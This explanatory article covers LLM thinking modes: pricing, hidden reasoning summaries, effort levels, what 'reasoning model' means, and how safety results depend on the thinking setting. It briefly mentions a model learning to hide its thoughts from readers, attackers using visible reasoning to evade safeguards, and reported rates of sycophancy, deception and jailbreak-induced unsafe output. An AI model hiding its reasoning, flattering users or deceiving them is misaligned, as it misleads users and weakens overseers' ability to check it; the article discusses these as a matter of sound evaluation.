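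Long conversations add two costs. Claude Opus 4.5 and the models numbered 4.6 and above keep the thinking from earlier turns, and customers pay for it again as input with each new message. Changing the effort level partway through can also be expensive. Anthropic can store the processed beginning of a conversation and reuse it for the next request, but its software writes the effort level into the prompt, so a new level can make the stored version useless. In Anthropic's demonstration, the second request reused 3,546 stored tokens. The third changed the effort from medium to low, and the system had to process and store all 3,546 again. Several recent Claude models let programmers change the level for a single message without this penalty.

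### What customers can see

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it showed customers the thinking they paid for "in raw form". It gave three reasons: users could check answers more easily, researchers could look for contradictions between the model's thinking and its replies, and the text was interesting to read. Anthropic withheld passages only in the rare cases where they might contain dangerous material.

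Anthropic also gave reasons to stop showing the thinking. Attackers might study it to find ways around the model's safeguards. More speculatively, a model that learned in training that people would read its thoughts might come to hide some of them. The company called the visible thinking a "research preview" and promised to reconsider it for later releases.

Anthropic later replaced the raw text with summaries written by a different model. Models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return a summary by default. Starting with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, models return an empty block unless the programmer requests the summary. No setting returns the raw text, which Anthropic says is to prevent misuse. Several recent models may also refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

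Customers pay for the full thinking whichever version they see. Hiding the summary makes the answer start sooner but doesn't lower the price. Google and OpenAI also withhold the raw text and charge for all of it. All three companies report how many thinking tokens a request used. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, 312 of the 348 output tokens are thinking, so the customer could read only about a tenth of the tokens they paid for. Customers could compare the bill with the text when they used Claude 3.7, but now they have to trust the company's count.

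### What more thinking buys

Claude 3.7's steady gain in accuracy from each doubling of its thinking tokens, which Anthropic plotted for the 2024 AIME, can be written as:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(thinking tokens)

Here a and b are constants, and b is the gain in percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 costs an extra 1.5 cents at the launch price. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 adds the same b points but costs an extra 48 cents, or 32 times as much per point. Returns therefore diminish even while accuracy keeps rising. The actual difference in cost was probably smaller, because Claude generally stopped before using its full allowance. The curve also describes only one model on one set of competition problems, where long reasoning is especially useful.

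Anthropic also tested Claude 3.7 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by running many attempts in parallel. The model scored 84.8% with computing power equivalent to 256 attempts per question, a budget of up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a separate model to pick the best answer. If every attempt had used its full budget, one question would have cost about $246 at the launch price. Anthropic did not offer this method to customers.

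A large gain in mathematics does not always carry over to other tasks. Qwen's finished 32-billion-parameter model, for example, was no better at using tools with thinking on than with it off.

The SimpleBench figures from 2026 suggest small gains for much more money or many more tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 77.3% for $0.96 a run, and its Pro version scored 79.2% for $5.64, nearly six times as much. Gemini 4 Carbon used about 14 times as many tokens per question as Gemini 4 Argon and scored 0.9 points higher, but these are different models, so thinking may not explain the gap. The link between tokens and scores is even weaker across companies, since Fable 5.2 came first with fewer tokens than Neon, Carbon or Hydrogen.

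A cleaner test changes only the effort level of a single model. Matt Bleifer, a product manager at Anthropic, did this in a May 2026 talk described in jc-aiwiki's *The thinking lever*. Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a traffic simulation at low, high and max effort. The results improved at each step, while token use rose to about twice the low-effort amount at high and ten times at max. This was a single demonstration without scores, chosen by a company that sells tokens, so it shows that more effort can help but not how often it does.

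Copes was less favourable about xhigh, the top level of Gemini 4 Neon. He judged from Adam Holter's chart of the model's four levels against cost that high is almost always a better choice.

Anthropic gives similar advice, which is more credible because the company would earn more if customers always chose max. It says that Fable 5.2 achieves most of its capability gain at high, and that max often adds only a little over xhigh. For Opus 4.7, it warns that max can lead to "overthinking" on some tasks, such as those that require output in a strict format. Anthropic's guidance includes no scores, so customers must run their own tests to learn how large these effects are.

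Switching to a better model can also help more than raising the effort level. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 at its lower effort levels often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. It tells customers considering xhigh or max on Haiku 5.5, its small model, to first compare the results, speed and cost with those of the larger Sonnet 5.5.

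## Does "reasoning model" still name a distinct class?

In 2024, customers could recognize a reasoning model by its name: OpenAI sold o1 as one and GPT-4o as an ordinary model. Many later models can answer with or without thinking, so whether they count depends on what the term means. People use it in at least four ways:

- by behaviour, for a model that generates thinking tokens before it answers
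- by training, for a model whose developers used reinforcement learning on long working
- by control, for a model with a thinking setting
- by performance, for a model that gives better answers when it thinks more

The companies switch between these meanings. OpenAI defines reasoning models by behaviour when it tells programmers that they "use internal reasoning tokens before producing a response". In the GPT-5 system card, it instead describes models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Google Cloud also defines its thinking models by training, and adds that they reason better than "equivalent base models". The differences hardly mattered for o1, which fitted all four definitions.

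### Four hard cases

The definitions disagree about models that don't always think, and about ordinary models that write out working when a user asks for it.

| Case | Behaviour | Training | Control | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off | no | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.1 at its default setting | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at its default setting | no | yes | yes | yes |
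| An ordinary model told to work step by step | partly | no | no | often |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses the same weights with thinking on or off. OpenAI listed GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, among its reasoning models but set its default effort level to "none", so a program that didn't choose a level got direct answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google lists the default as "Model does not think", though a caller can set a budget of 512 to 24,576 thinking tokens. In a later Google list of 12 models, it is the only one with thinking off by default. Google Cloud, however, lists the model's default as an automatic budget of up to 8,192 tokens. Either the default differs between Google's two services or one of the pages is wrong.

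The definition by behaviour classifies answers better than it classifies models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would count as a reasoning model only when a user turned thinking on. The definition also depends on where the working appears. An ordinary model told to "think step by step" puts its working in the answer, so it produces no thinking tokens in the strict sense. But a programmer could tell it to write the working between tags and hide that part, and users would see little difference.

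The definition by training handles the first three cases well, because a model's training stays the same when a user changes a setting. But it leaves out some models that people usually call reasoning models, such as the smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to think mainly by imitating larger ones. A looser definition that counts any training on long step-by-step reasoning would include them. Outsiders also have to take a company's word for how it trained a model, unless the company publishes the details, as DeepSeek and Qwen did.

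Defining reasoning models by whether they have a setting for thinking excludes DeepSeek-R1, which always thought and had no such setting at launch. This definition can also include models that don't think. Tinfoil's *Reasoning effort*, a guide from a company that hosts openly available models, notes that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B accepts an effort setting without error but produces no reasoning.

Defining a reasoning model as one that performs better when it thinks first would include too many models. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to school mathematics problems raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. That model came out more than two years before o1. The gain from thinking also varies with the task, so a model could count as a reasoning model for mathematics but not for using tools.

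### The argument that the class has dissolved

Training on long working is therefore the most useful of the four definitions, but it may no longer separate one leading model from another. If a distinct class must leave some models out, and all the leading models now think, then "reasoning model" has become another name for "leading model".

The first premise is sound as a claim about usefulness but too strong as a claim about meaning. "Colour television" still accurately describes nearly every television on sale, but shops no longer use the phrase because it doesn't help anyone choose. Google Cloud already writes as if the separate class of reasoning models belonged to the past, recommending the high thinking level for tasks that customers may previously have given to "specialized reasoning models".

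The table shows which models let the caller turn thinking off as of autumn 2026. This is one way to test the second premise.

| Maker | No off switch | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5, at high effort or below; Sonnet 5.5, in part |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon, Hydrogen, Carbon and Argon | none in the Gemini 4 family |
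| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Tinfoil | |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, on Tinfoil | |
| Alibaba | | Qwen3.8-Max |

The Anthropic entries come from settings Anthropic listed in late November. Sonnet 5.5 rejects the ordinary off switch but accepts a setting called "between_tools", which stops it from thinking before it answers. If the model has no tools to call, the customer gets only the answer's text. OpenAI rejects requests to run GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol without reasoning, but its October guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as accepting such requests. Gemini 4's lowest setting is "low", and Google Cloud returns an error for anything lower.

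The Chinese models are more mixed. Tinfoil, a third-party host, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 "always use reasoning" and run at max effort by default, though the makers' own services may offer other settings. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had a switch for thinking. DeepSeek combined thinking and non-thinking modes in one model with V3.1 in August 2025, and its documentation has since described thinking as a mode.

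The option to turn thinking off has disappeared over successive versions of the larger American models. Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't think unless the caller asks. Opus 5 thinks by default, but callers can turn this off except at the top two effort levels. In Opus 5.5, they can't turn it off at all. GPT-6 Sol accepts "none" as a thinking setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol don't. The lowest setting on Google's Flash models was a budget of zero in version 2.5 and "minimal" in 3.6, and it has been "low" from 3.7 onwards.

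The companies give little explanation for removing the switch, but problems with the direct mode may be part of the reason. Anthropic warns that with thinking off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, so the customer's software may not run it. Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the customer has also asked for output in JSON, a strict data format. A company that removes the off switch no longer has to fix such faults or test a second mode.

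The second premise is therefore close to true for the newest large models, but not for the full range of models on offer. Of the 19 models Anthropic lists, 10 still let callers turn thinking off at some effort level, and seven leave it off by default.

### A missing off switch doesn't mean constant thinking

Adaptive thinking lets models without a thinking switch, such as Claude Opus 5.5, answer easy requests directly. Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of its thinking guide, covers several Gemini 4 models and tells programmers to write software that handles replies without thoughts. Tinfoil gives similar advice for GLM-5.3, which may answer simple prompts without visible reasoning. This is weaker evidence that the model skips reasoning, since the host may not show the text.

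Programmers can sometimes prevent thinking indirectly by requiring a model to use a particular tool. Where Anthropic allows this, the reply begins with the tool call and contains no thinking block. Anthropic allows it for Claude Fable 5, which has no setting to turn thinking off, but removed the option in Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

A more accurate version of the second premise is that all the leading models can think, and several now decide when to do so. If a customer asks Opus 5.5 to name a country's capital, it may answer without thinking first, as GPT-4o did in 2024.

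### Where the distinction survives

Defenders of the term can reply that thinking and direct answers still differ in practice, especially where speed and cost matter. OpenAI recommends the "none" setting for voice applications, fast information retrieval and classification (sorting items into categories). Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite runs at the minimal thinking level unless the caller raises it.

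Google has gone back to selling two models for live conversation. On 15 September 2026, it released Gemini 3.8 Live for most voice applications and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking for those that need more reasoning in the background. The split resembles the one between GPT-4o and o1 but is less sharp, because Google also lists "interleaved reasoning" among the features of Gemini 3.8 Live, the faster model. The two therefore differ in how much they reason.

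The two modes can also require different code from a customer, and a programmer who ignores the difference may get an error. When reasoning is on, OpenAI tells programmers to remove settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. On the company's older Chat Completions interface, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call a customer's functions only with reasoning off.

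Some models are still outside the class, including Llama 3.3 70B, which developers can still choose. But most of the clear examples are old or small, which supports the argument that the class is no longer distinct at the top of the market. The reply is stronger as a defence of the distinction between modes, because a customer choosing a setting for GPT-6 Luna still has to decide whether to pay for thinking.

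### Comparing models with and without thinking

How much this decision matters depends on the task. The cleanest tests keep the weights the same and change only the mode. Qwen ran such a test and found that thinking mode brought a large gain in mathematics but none in tool use.

The best-known comparison is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The models attempted four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking gave a clear advantage on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero with or without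 thinking. As the puzzles approached that size, the thinking models began to write shorter reasoning, even though they had tokens left.

Critics mostly attacked the result for large puzzles. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. Apple allowed about 64,000 tokens, fewer than two per move, which is too few to list every move. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen later said the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about the impossible puzzles was correct.

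*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the tests. On river crossings that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still began to fail at around eight disks, which take only 255 moves, so the token limit can't fully explain the failures. These objections don't undermine Apple's results for small and medium puzzles. For those results, the Claude comparison is stronger evidence than the comparison of R1 with V3, because R1 and V3 also differ in training.

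In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They filled its thinking section with the statement that it had finished thinking, and the model then went straight to its solution. With a limit of about 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics contest, compared with 28.9% with normal thinking.

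The low token limit explains much of this gap, because it cut off normal thinking before the model had finished. The experiment also removed only the separate thinking section, so the model could still write out steps in its solution. Even so, the result shows that thinking can be the worse choice when tokens are scarce. Ma and colleagues also found that several short attempts run in parallel could match one long attempt and finish sooner, given a good way to choose among the answers.

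More thinking can make a model's answers worse, even when tokens are plentiful. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on simple counting questions that included irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted by these details as their reasoning grew longer.

Yue and colleagues (2025) studied how much the training itself adds by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but with a few hundred attempts per problem, the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training mostly made correct solutions more likely and added few that the original models couldn't already produce.

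*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) also weakens the idea that training on long written reasoning creates a fundamentally different kind of model. Venhoff and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity that go with steps such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. They then induced these patterns in ordinary models at selected moments, without changing any weights. In the best case, this closed 91% of the gap in mathematics scores, and the researchers had to intervene on only 12% of the tokens. However, the method still needs a thinking model to help choose when to induce the patterns.

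### What a safety test describes

If the same model can behave differently with and without thinking, a safety result applies only to the setting that was tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card partly addressed this by reporting separate results for gpt-5-main, the fast model, and gpt-5-thinking. On prompts designed to trick the models into producing violent content, gpt-5-main gave unsafe output in 5.2% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 0.1%. A single figure for "GPT-5" would have hidden that difference. On a measure of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, gpt-5-main scored 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040, where lower is better.

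In the card, OpenAI reported four tests of deception for gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3, but gave no figures for gpt-5-main, which answered most questions in ChatGPT. It also didn't repeat its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs the thinking model with extra parallel computation. OpenAI considered the existing results "strong proxies". That is plausible for refusing harmful requests, but less so for dangerous abilities, since extra computation may help a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

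Hybrid models make separate reporting harder because one name covers every setting. With adaptive thinking, even a single setting produces some replies with thinking and some without. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 1% of harmful requests when it thinks and 5% when it doesn't. If it thinks about 60% of the harmful requests in a test, the overall rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. If it thinks about only 20% of those that real users send, the rate is 4.2%, although the model and the setting haven't changed.

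Testers can also record the wrong setting by accident. If a program changes the thinking setting between a tool call and its result, Anthropic silently disables thinking for that request. Anthropic advises programmers to check whether the reply contains thinking blocks. The model can change too, because since 8 October 2026 Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who repeats an old test under the old name is therefore testing a newer model.

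A useful safety report would therefore give the exact model version, thinking setting, effort level and output limit, and the share of replies in which the model thought. Testers should also try the lowest and highest settings customers can choose, because a good result at the default doesn't rule out problems at either end.
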